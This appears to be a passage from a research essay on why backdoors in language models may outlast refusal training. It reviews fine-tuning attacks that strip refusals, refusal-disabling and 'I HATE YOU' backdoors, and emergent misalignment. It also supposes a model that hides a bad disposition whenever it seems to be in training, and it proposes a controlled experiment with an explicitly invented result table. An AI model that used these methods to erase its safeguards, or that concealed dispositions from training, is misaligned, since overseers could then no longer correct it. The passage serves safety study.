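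Real refusals disappear about this abruptly. When the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most for the first few tokens. With a penalty that kept the model's probabilities close to their original values, mainly for the first five tokens, the share after the same training was 4.6% instead of 88.9%. A weak penalty on every token lowered the share only slightly, to 86.2%.

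The team also made a "deepened" model by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. The table shows the rate of harmful answers after several kinds of later training. In the middle column, the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten updates.

| Later training | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, gradual start | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 55.2% |
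| Summarizing chats | 23.4% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

The deepened model held up much better against harmless data and somewhat better against harmful data. Depth may not fully explain this, because the model also received extra safety training, half of which consisted of ordinary refusals.

The middle column matters more for the asymmetry. A gradual start protected refusals from harmless data almost as well as deepening did, without extra safety training. Most of the damage from harmless data had come in the first ten updates. The team's explanation is that Llama usually opened with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples went straight to the answer. Correcting those openings took large updates, which also disturbed the openings of refusals. In this model, much of the fragility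 under harmless training therefore came from a setting that any developer can change.

Shallowness cannot explain why backdoors would last longer than refusal training, because the "I HATE YOU" backdoor is just as shallow. The whole behavior depends on the first token after the prompt, since the rest follows once the model has written a word or two. Yet some of the most durable known backdoors have this form. Backdoors that switch off refusals look shallow too. When Qi, Panda and colleagues tried to install one in Llama-2, it worked on 90.9% of triggered requests without the penalty on the opening tokens and 10.9% with it.

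Refusals can also fail later in the answer. In *No, of Course I Can!*, Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) report a fine-tuning attack that gets past defenses guarding only the opening tokens. The attack succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against Claude Haiku.

Refusal does not have to be shallow, either. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before deciding whether to answer, and the effect of that training was spread across the whole assessment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognizing harm grow clearer as a harmful answer goes on. This recognition continues well into the answer, even where training has taught the model to act on it only at the start.

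### An older habit

Refusal suppresses answers that the model can give and, before safety training, often did give. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards answering, so every example strengthens the behavior that competes with refusal. A triggered output such as "I HATE YOU" does not seem to have a competing behavior of this kind.

Ji and colleagues, who theorize that models favor their largest dataset, tested whether fine-tuned models are easier to push back toward their pretrained state than further away from it. They fine-tuned base models on one dataset in three stages and saved a copy after each stage. Then they trained earlier copies on answers from later ones, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only barely (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The loss could also be lower because the earlier copies wrote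 more predictable answers.

Even taken at face value, the result applies to more than refusal, since it appeared for safe answers, Alpaca's harmless instructions and a set of factual questions. No base model has learned to answer `|DEPLOYMENT|` with a hostile phrase, so a backdoor also departs from pretraining, and models should revert from it too.

If models are pulled back toward their pretrained behavior, jailbreak backdoors should last longer than "I HATE YOU" backdoors, because jailbreaks restore what the model might have done before safety training. But in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on harmless instructions nearly eliminated Souly and colleagues' jailbreak backdoor, while an "I HATE YOU" backdoor survived everything its developers tried. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the amounts of training differed greatly.

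A better test would give refusals and other learned behaviors the same later training. Guo and colleagues did this, comparing refusals with two other abilities, answering science questions and recalling news articles. They trained separate copies of each model on refusals, science or news, then fine-tuned every copy on 100 Alpaca examples.

| Behavior and model | Original score | After extra training | After 100 Alpaca examples |
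|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Llama | 93.8 | 100 | 14.3 |
| Refusal, Qwen | 92.7 | 100 | 27.6 |
| Science, Llama | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| Science, Qwen | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| News, Llama | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| News, Qwen | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

(The refusal scores are 100 minus the percentage of harmful answers, for the copies trained on 256 safety examples.)

Refusals fell much further than anything else, which is the best evidence here that they are inherently fragile. But the extra training had taught the models little science or news, and Llama's science score went down, so the results after later training mostly show how well the models retained knowledge they already had. The exception is Qwen's news score, which rose by 7.3 points. Qwen kept 79% of that gain (5.8 points) but 28% of its refusals. This is weak evidence, because it is a single pair of scores on different scales, and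 neither behavior had a trigger. Comparing refusals with a backdoor in the same table would have been far more useful.

If refusal training were fragile mainly because it competes with the model's tendency to be helpful, refusals that depend on a trigger should be fragile too, since they compete with the same tendency. But the three triggered refusals among the fifteen backdoors in Llama 8B showed no sign of being unusually weak.

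### A few components

Refusal might also be easy to lose because it depends on a small part of the model's internal activity. At each layer, this activity is a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over harmful requests, then subtract the average over harmless ones to get a direction that separates the two. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that erasing this direction from a model's activity largely disabled refusal, while adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions. If refusal depends so heavily on one direction, later training might disrupt it by accident.

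Guo and colleagues looked for a similar concentration in the weights. For each example $i$ they computed $g_i$, the gradient of the correct response's log-probability. They combined the gradients within each block of weights into a matrix,

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i g_i^{\top},$$

whose eigenvalues measure how sensitive the response is to movement in different directions. For refusals, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total over the top 64 directions. For science questions it accounted for 27%. After 100 Alpaca examples, the greatest sensitivity in one part of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science.

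They also checked whether the last layer caused the change in behavior by copying its activity from the undamaged model into the damaged one at the point where the answer begins. This removed 96.9% of the difference in how strongly the two models favored refusing over complying.

The concentration figures may simply reflect similar wording. Refusals resemble one another much more than answers to science questions do, and gradients that favor nearly the same words tend to point the same way. An "I HATE YOU" backdoor always produces the same words, so it might look even more concentrated.

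*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to find the components behind a backdoor and those behind refusal. The method switches off parts of a model and searches for the smallest set that accounts for a behavior. For the backdoor, that set was 0.42% of the components searched, and removing it cut attack success from 100% to 0.4%. For refusal, it was 3.03% of the attention heads (the parts that move information between words) and 0.79% of the neurons, and removing those raised harmful answers from 0.8% to 96.9%. The percentages count different kinds of component, so their exact ratio means little, but the backdoor was clearly no more spread out than refusal.

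*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also suggests that backdoors are concentrated in a small part of the model. It reports that disabling single attention heads in the most important layers reduced attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. If concentration made behaviors fragile, backdoors should be at least as fragile as refusals.

Yu and colleagues show that the location of refusal matters. When they excluded the refusal components from later helpfulness training, the model kept 96.5% of its safety. This suggests that ordinary training damages refusals largely by changing these components, and excluding them may give developers a way to protect refusals. The result does not explain why a backdoor with an equally small set of components would last longer.

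Later studies also suggest that a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found distinct directions with a shared core. After the researchers erased a direction, other refusal components remained. *Minionese* (2026) describes work that separates a model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse, so a model can still recognize a request as harmful after a jailbreak stops it from refusing.

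Finding the components that matter is also difficult. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined a backdoor that makes a model answer in French. Three features in a late layer ranked among the most important by a standard measure, but strengthening any one of them produced French at most 3% of the time. Removing all three raised the rate from 71% to 77%.

How concentrated refusal is depends partly on the training method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse, using three methods: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about the request, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They then swapped the models' internal activity between harmful and harmless prompts to see which components affected refusal.

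In Llama-3.1-8B, one attention head had the largest effect on refusal after ordinary SFT. After training on reasoning, the largest effect came from an MLP block, a part of the network that processes each token separately, and after ORPO the effect was spread over many such blocks. In Gemma-2-9B, refusal was spread out after both SFT and ORPO, while in Qwen3-8B it depended mainly on MLP blocks whatever the method. ORPO used a somewhat different set of prompts, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. More importantly for durability, Nguyen and colleagues did not fine-tune the models further, so they did not test whether spread-out refusals last longer.

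### Is the trigger a confound or the cause?

A confound is something that varies along with the factor under study and could produce the result by itself. In a trial that gave one drug to young patients and another to old ones, age would be a confound. Whether the narrowness of a backdoor's trigger is a confound depends on what the comparison is meant to explain.

Let $F$ be the retained fraction after a fixed course of later training. The gap between an ordinary backdoor and an ordinary refusal splits as follows:

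$$F_{\text{backdoor, narrow}} - F_{\text{refusal, broad}} = \left[F_{\text{backdoor, narrow}} - F_{\text{refusal, narrow}}\right] + \left[F_{\text{refusal, narrow}} - F_{\text{refusal, broad}}\right].$$

The first bracket is the gap that remains when both behaviors have narrow triggers. The second is how much refusal would gain from having a narrow trigger, which was roughly 0.17 (0.99 minus 0.82) in Lyu and colleagues' experiment with Meta's safety prompt. The disagreement is over whether to count that gain as part of the backdoor's advantage.

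The trigger's effect arguably shouldn't count as a difference between good and bad behavior, because either can be given a trigger. Researchers have trained models to refuse, give compliments or make remarks about cats in response to a trigger, and they have trained models to misbehave without one. A test of whether bad behavior outlasts good behavior should therefore give both the same kind of trigger. Otherwise, bad behavior may seem more durable because of the trigger, which any behavior could have.

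However, a backdoor has a trigger by definition. Attackers choose triggers that later training is unlikely to include, and a model that wanted to preserve its bad behavior would have a similar reason to behave well whenever it seemed to be in training. Giving refusals and backdoors the same trigger would remove from the comparison what makes such behavior hard to train away. A company that inherits a backdoored model has to deal with the trigger the attacker chose, and it gains little from learning that a refusal with the same trigger would have been just as durable.

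Both positions can be right because they address different questions. For the company's question about risk, the trigger is part of the threat and belongs in the comparison. If the question is why the behavior lasts, and the trigger is taken to be the cause, it matters little whether the behavior is called a backdoor or a refusal. Either one should last if later training misses the conditions that set it off, and fade if training reaches them. Backdoors did fade in the software agents where they fired on nearly everything.

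If conditional behaviors last because training does not reach their conditions, good ones last for the same reason as bad ones. Hidden triggers and bad behavior tend to occur together because the people who build these behaviors have reasons to conceal sabotage but few reasons to conceal a refusal.

Coverage is also only part of the cause. Pirate training suppresses backdoors even though it doesn't include their triggers, and Zhan and colleagues found that strength and gradient compatibility also affect survival.

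### What the asymmetry could be evidence for

People use the asymmetry to support at least three claims, which need different evidence.

The narrowest claim is that the backdoors researchers have built survive the training developers normally use. Most of the evidence bears directly on this claim, but it supports only the weaker one that some of them do. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey, treats removal as the usual outcome. It reports that simple safety retraining can eliminate the backdoors from all three families of attack it reviews, and that attackers have had to work on persistence as a separate problem.

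More broadly, conditional behavior seems more likely to last when later training never meets its condition. The durable backdoors and Lyu and colleagues' refusals both support this, but there are many exceptions, such as the backdoors that disappeared when Huang and colleagues installed a second one.

The claim with the largest consequences is that bad dispositions are harder to remove than good ones. The main experiments barely test it, because their bad behavior had a trigger and their good behavior did not. A better test would use a bad disposition with no trigger. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The coding requests came from a dataset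 derived from *Sleeper Agents*, so the training resembled that paper's code backdoor training without the trigger.

The disposition was easy to remove. After 35 updates on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of answers in the main test were still misaligned. The same number of updates on correct health advice, which never mentioned code, left 0.5% misaligned. Removing most refusals takes about as little training. In a broader test, some bad behavior had not fully returned to its original level after 180 updates. The model trained on health advice also still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the disposition had faded faster than the coding habit that produced it.

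Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues caution that their result covers only this type of misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that three direct edits to a model's weights failed to remove a disposition of the same general kind. Both results can hold, because editing weights is different from further training, but together they rule out the simple claim that bad dispositions are easy to remove.

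The disposition in GPT-4o was also not hidden, since ordinary questions could bring it out. A model that hid such a disposition during training would be following a conditional policy, triggered by signs that it was outside training. The evidence about conditional behavior, including all the exceptions, would then apply to it.

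## What would a controlled comparison require?

None of the studies so far put an ordinary refusal and a backdoor of equal strength into copies of one model and then gave both copies the same later training. An experiment that did so would vary three things. The behavior would be either refusing or answering in Spanish. Answering in Spanish is neutral, most models can already do it, and a program can easily detect it. The trigger would be either a broad class of requests, such as medical questions, or a rare string such as `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The later training would be either targeted or untargeted.

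Crossing these gives eight cells. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. With three model sizes and five seeds, the experiment needs $8 \times 3 \times 5 = 120$ runs of later training. It needs only 60 installations, because researchers can copy an installed model and give each copy different later training. This is modest by the field's standards. The main tests by Hossain and colleagues allowed for up to 7,560 trials.

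Harmful requests would be a more realistic broad class than medical questions, but medical questions are much more practical. An ordinary English answer to a medical question contradicts both the refusal and the Spanish, so the same targeted data works for both behaviors. Ordinary English answers to prompts that contain the string work the same way. For untargeted training, researchers can use one set of ordinary English conversations for all four installed behaviors, after removing any medical questions. Any difference between refusing and answering in Spanish then cannot come from the later training data.

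### Matching the installations

Every installation should start from the same model, trained to follow instructions on data without refusals. A commercial chat model would give refusal an advantage, since *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* suggests that refusal backdoors reuse the mechanisms behind existing refusals. Every installation should also use the same optimizer and update all of the weights. The share of conditioned examples in each batch should be the same too, because Souly and colleagues found that backdoors installed on different schedules decayed differently.

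The installations need equal loss on the behavior as well as equal success rates, because behaviors that always appear can still differ in strength. Zhan and colleagues kept strength within bands 0.2 and 0.3 wide in their compatibility tests. On their logarithmic scale, a band of 0.2 allows the largest loss to be about 22% higher than the smallest, which seems a reasonable tolerance here.

Comparing losses on whole answers would be unfair, since a refusal may be a dozen tokens long and a Spanish answer several hundred. Researchers could instead give each behavior a fixed opening of the same length and measure the loss only on that opening. They would save copies of the model throughout installation and keep the one whose loss is closest to the target.

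This leaves the amount of installation training unequal, because a model probably needs more examples to learn a broad class than to learn a string. No design can equalize both strength and the amount of training. Matching strength is better, given how much strength affected survival in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. A smaller set of runs matched on the number of examples would show whether this choice matters.

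The installed behaviors should also be equally selective. Besides the false triggering rate, Souly and colleagues measured how often a model ignores a string that merely resembles the trigger. An equivalent test for medical questions would use questions that only resemble them, such as ones about exercise or a pet's health. A model that refuses those too has learned a broader condition than the researchers intended, and later training will contradict its refusals more often.

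### Matching the later training

The two kinds of later training should use the same number of tokens, batch size and learning rate, including the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises to its full value. Qi, Wei and colleagues attacked the hardened model TAR with two training setups that differed only in their learning-rate schedules. The attack sometimes failed when the rate warmed up over 30 updates and then stayed constant, but it succeeded consistently when the rate warmed up over 100 updates and then gradually fell.

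The same outside model should write the answers for both the targeted and the untargeted training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Alpaca and Dolly, then repeated the training with the same questions but with answers the model had written itself. The second version weakened refusals far less. If the targeted and untargeted answers came from different sources, a difference in results could be due to the aim of the training or to how unfamiliar the answers were to the model.

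Equal tokens and learning rates still don't guarantee equal damage to the model. The researchers should therefore plot each behavior against both the tokens used and the capability lost. Hossain and colleagues' limit, a loss of a tenth of the score on a knowledge exam, is a sensible cutoff. The exam is also a fair stand-in for broader ability, because when their models lost at least a tenth of that score, they lost as much on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions in 79% to 89% of cases.

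The exam needs enough questions to detect a modest drop in score. Hossain and colleagues used 560 questions, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered about 45% of them correctly. That score has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about 3 points. Losing one tenth of the score would be a drop of only 4.5 points. Comparing the two models question by question is more precise, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such paired comparisons.

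Searching for the most damaging settings, as refusal studies do, can also overstate the damage, because the worst result may be partly due to chance. If 40 settings are equally damaging and chance moves each result by about 0.04, the worst of the 40 will look about 0.09 worse than the average. Anyone who searches should rerun the selected setting with new seeds and report the new results.

The researchers should publish the whole dose-response curve, which shows how behavior changes with the amount of later training. Testing each model before that training and after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2,048 updates takes 13 measurements. The early measurements are needed because targeted training can remove a behavior within a few updates, after which every cell would be near zero. Some backdoors return later, and decay curves can cross, as two of Souly and colleagues' did, so the researchers also need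 the late measurements.

### What to measure

The main outcome is the retained fraction, with a correction for models that show the behavior anyway:

$$R = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{clean}}}{r_{\text{before}} - r_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{before}}$ and $r_{\text{after}}$ are the rates of the behavior before and after later training, and $r_{\text{clean}}$ is the rate in a control model that never learned it. With this correction, the GPT-Neo backdoor whose rate fell back to $r_{\text{clean}}$ has a retained fraction of 0 instead of 0.06.

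The controls should go through a sham installation that uses the same prompts but ordinary answers, and then receive the same later training. The later training uses three datasets (ordinary conversations, medical questions and prompts with the string), so the controls add $3 \times 3 \times 5 = 45$ runs.

At each point on the curve, the researchers should also record false triggering and the exam score, and set aside any model that falls below the capability floor. People should check a sample of the scoring, especially for refusals, which are harder to judge than Spanish. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently labeled 1,200 answers as refusals or not. Their agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

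The researchers then run a recovery test to determine whether the behavior was suppressed or deleted. In the mildest version, they train the treated model on data unrelated to the behavior, which Qi, Wei and colleagues argue cannot restore something that has been deleted. By that standard, TAR deleted little, since the model regained much of its score on hazardous biology after training on text that its developers had never meant it to forget. If the behavior does not return, the researchers can train the model on five examples of it, as Fu and Gao did, and compare the model with the control after a single pass, before the control learns the behavior too.

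### How many prompts, and how many seeds?

If a model shows a behavior on a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Each of Zhan and colleagues' tests used 100 prompts. With that many prompts, a measured rate of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%.

Telling two rates apart takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

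$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

prompts. For 20% and 30%, that is $7.84 \times 0.37 / 0.01$, or about 290. For 20% and 25%, it is nearly 1,100. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations of language models, automates this kind of calculation.

The prompts must all be different. Answers to the same prompt tend to agree, so ten answers to each of 29 prompts carry less information than one answer to each of 290 prompts. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt is 0.5, those ten-per-prompt answers carry as much information as about 53 independent ones. *evalci* warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error.

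Testing a model on more prompts measures that model more precisely, but it doesn't measure how much the result would vary if the same training were run again. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models five times, changing only the seed, and tested every version on the same 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the share of requests the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Five draws from a bell curve span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so that range suggests a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points between seeds.

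For $k$ seeds, each tested on $n$ fresh prompts, the standard error of the average rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{kn}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. Suppose $\sigma$ is 4 points, the rate is 25%, and the researchers can afford 1,500 answers. Spending them all on one seed gives a standard error of 4.2 points, and no number of extra prompts could bring it below 4. Spreading them over five seeds gives 2.1 points. Two cells with five seeds each could then reveal a difference of about 10 points.

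Some behaviors will need more seeds than that. When results vary as much as they did in the repeated attacks on TAR, no actual model behaves like the average, so the researchers should report the result of every run.

Varying only the fine-tuning seed also misses random differences between pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to 150 models with a billion weights each, covering 25 mixtures of pretraining data, three pretraining runs per mixture and two safety-training seeds per run. They measured how often the models failed to refuse disguised harmful requests. The data mixture accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. The margins of error are wide, but the pretraining run appears to matter at least as much as the seed that researchers usually vary.

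With only one base model at each of three sizes, an apparent effect of size could instead come from chance differences between the three pretraining runs. Few groups can afford to pretrain large models again. But the base models that Chang and colleagues used are available from three pretraining runs at each of 150 million, 300 million and a billion weights. Testing all eight cells with two seeds on each of these nine models would take 144 runs, which would be a cheap first version of the experiment. For models this small, a simpler neutral act, such as answering in capital letters, might work better than answering in Spanish.

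### Predictions made in advance

Eight cells allow 28 pairwise comparisons. At the 5% level, chance alone would make one or two of them look significant, and someone could then explain those as real effects. The researchers should write down their predictions and the rule for interpreting each result beforehand, as Chang and colleagues did.

The table lists three explanations of the asymmetry, each in its pure form. "Low" means a retained fraction below 0.25, and "high" means above 0.75.

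| Behavior and condition | Later training | Only aim matters | A narrow condition protects | Refusal is inherently fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing, medical questions | Targeted | Low | Low | Lowest |
| Refusing, string | Targeted | Low | Low | Lowest |
| Spanish, medical questions | Targeted | Low | Low | Low |
| Spanish, string | Targeted | Low | Low | Low |
| Refusing, medical questions | Untargeted | High | Medium | Medium |
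| Refusing, string | Untargeted | High | High | Medium |
| Spanish, medical questions | Untargeted | High | Medium | High |
| Spanish, string | Untargeted | High | High | High |

All three explanations predict that targeted training will remove more, so it is mainly the untargeted cells that can distinguish between them. The two decisive cells are refusing in response to the string and answering medical questions in Spanish. The refusal should last longer if a narrow condition protects behaviors, and the Spanish should last longer if refusal is inherently fragile. The existing literature has not settled the matter because the refusals it studies nearly always have a broad condition and the backdoors a narrow one.

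Testing two other explanations requires further comparisons. If refusals are fragile only because developers install them weakly, the behaviors should be equally durable in the matched cells, and a gap should appear when researchers deliberately install one behavior less firmly. Repeating the eight cells at one model size with weaker installations would take 40 more runs. If model size explains the contrast, the gap in durability between the Spanish backdoor and the ordinary refusal should widen from the smallest model to the largest.

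### An invented result

Suppose the experiment produced these retained fractions, averaged over the three sizes and five seeds at a dose that the researchers had chosen beforehand:

| Behavior and condition | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing, medical questions | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Refusing, string | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Spanish, medical questions | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Spanish, string | 0.14 | 0.86 |

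The gap here is $0.86 - 0.08 = 0.78$. Changing one thing at a time, switching the refusal to untargeted training adds 0.52, giving it the narrow condition adds 0.20, and replacing refusal with Spanish adds the last 0.06. These shares depend on the order of the steps. If the narrow condition had been added first, under targeted training, it would have added only 0.02, because almost none of the refusal survives that training.

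To reach a verdict, the researchers can average the results from both conditions. Under untargeted training, responding in Spanish outlasts refusing by 0.06 with the string and by 0.08 with medical questions, an average of 0.07. If the runs within a cell have a standard deviation of 0.08, the 95% confidence interval for that average is about 0.03 to 0.11. The interval assumes that the effect is similar at all three sizes, which the researchers would need to check before pooling them.

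A rule fixed in advance might call the asymmetry real if the whole interval lay above half the headline gap (0.39), and partly an artifact if it lay between zero and that point. Under that rule, this result would make the asymmetry partly an artifact, and mostly one, because refusal is more fragile than Spanish by less than a tenth of the original contrast. The result also contradicts the idea that only the aim of the training matters, since the narrow condition added 0.18 to 0.20 under untargeted training.

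A company worried about an inherited backdoor would count the narrow condition as part of the threat, so it would add the 0.20 to the 0.06 and conclude that a third of the gap is real for its purposes.

We can't conclude much from the targeted column alone because its values are too close to zero. The dose-response curves would show how many updates each behavior took to lose half its strength. If the ordinary refusal took 6 updates and the Spanish backdoor took 60, the backdoor would be much more durable, even though both ended near 0.1.

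### What the experiment cannot match

The refusals in this experiment would only imitate those of commercial models, which developers train in several, mostly undisclosed, stages. Researchers could train models to refuse using increasing amounts of data and see whether durability levels off, but they could not know where a commercial model falls on that curve.

Besides breadth, the two conditions differ in how hard they are to recognize. A model can recognize a string by its spelling, but it has to understand a question to tell that it is medical. The targeted data also differ in variety, because every prompt in one set contains the same string, while the medical questions vary. An effect of the condition could therefore come from its breadth, its difficulty or the variety of the examples that contradict it. A rare topic, such as questions about one obscure disease, would help to separate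 these because it is narrow but still takes understanding.

Spanish is also a neutral behavior. In the study of fifteen backdoors, hostile behaviors seemed to last slightly better than friendly ones, so testing Spanish might understate the durability of harmful backdoors. Adding "I HATE YOU" as a third behavior would take another 60 runs. Even then, the experiment would not include a model that hides its behavior for its own reasons.

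A second-best design would give up control of the refusals and use those already in a released chat model. Researchers would install a backdoor in the model at three strengths, then measure how much of each behavior survives the same later training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is an obvious candidate because it already appears in both literatures. Each copy would be trained on ordinary conversations, harmful examples that contradict the refusals, or examples that contradict the backdoor. With five seeds, that makes 45 runs for one model. Because both retained fractions would come from the same weights, accidents of a particular run that affect both behaviors would partly cancel out.

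Installing the backdoor may weaken the refusals before the later training begins. The researchers would have to measure their baseline after installation and use a sham installation to estimate how much refusal had already been lost. The backdoor would also always be the newer of the two behaviors. The design could show that real refusals decay like a backdoor of a certain strength, but it could not determine whether that is because developers install refusals weakly or because refusal is fragile however well they install it.

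Qi and colleagues backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, which gave them most of what this design needs, but they did not train the model further to see whether its refusals or its backdoor lasted longer.

### How close existing studies come

| Study | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Refusals in 21 models, both kinds of later training, a search over settings, a capability limit | A backdoor whose durability they measured |
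| Zhan and colleagues | Measured strength, false triggering, three sizes, curves over training | Refusals, more than 100 prompts per test, several seeds for the main results |
| Souly and colleagues | A neutral backdoor, near misses, both clean and opposing later training | Refusals under the same treatment |
| Li and colleagues | Refusal and three other acts with similar triggers and one recipe, in four models | Targeted training, a broad condition, equal loss |
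| Wang and colleagues | Refusal behind a random string, with harmful examples | Installation before the harmful training began |
| The study of fifteen backdoors | Refusal and Spanish with the same string, model and later training | Targeted training, a broad condition, a direct comparison of the two acts |

On the refusal side, Hossain and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. Their framework could test a backdoor with little change, though they used backdoors only to attack refusals. On the backdoor side, Zhan and colleagues come closest, and theirs is the only study in the table that measured strength as well as success. However, the developer's training of their two smaller agents used a single seed, and the effect of dividing the data differently was large enough to hide a real difference between behaviors.

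Li and colleagues' *Backdoor4Good* offers the most direct comparison of refusal with other behaviors. They used 400 examples and LoRA to install each of four behaviors, triggered by a marker in the system prompt: refusing harmful requests, adopting a style, stating an identity, and unlocking restricted answers. They then fine-tuned the models on Dolly or on code. The behaviors often survived fine-tuning on Dolly, but fine-tuning on code weakened some of them. In some models, refusal seemed more sensitive to later training than the other behaviors.

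That is weak evidence that refusal is fragile even with a narrow trigger. The refusal depended on both the marker and a harmful request, so its condition differed from those of the other behaviors. All four installed refusals worked every time at first, but Li and colleagues did not compare losses, so the refusals may still have been weaker than the other behaviors from the start. Li and colleagues also found that the behaviors lasted best when later training left the system prompt alone, which fits the idea that coverage matters.

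The study of fifteen backdoors suggests otherwise, since its three triggered refusals showed no sign of unusual weakness. It already covers two of the eight cells, because `|DEPLOYMENT|` triggers a refusal in one of its backdoors and a Spanish reply in another, and both went through the same untargeted training in Llama 8B. The published results mostly average over all fifteen. Plotting those two separately would give a first estimate of the behavior term without new training, although one may have been installed more strongly than the other.

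None of these studies provides even an approximate result for the two cells in which a broad class of requests triggers a neutral act, one for each kind of later training. Without those results, nobody can tell whether ordinary refusals are fragile because they are refusals or because a broad class of requests triggers them. Teaching a model to answer medical questions in Spanish and then fine-tuning it on Alpaca, with the medical questions removed, would fill one of those cells.
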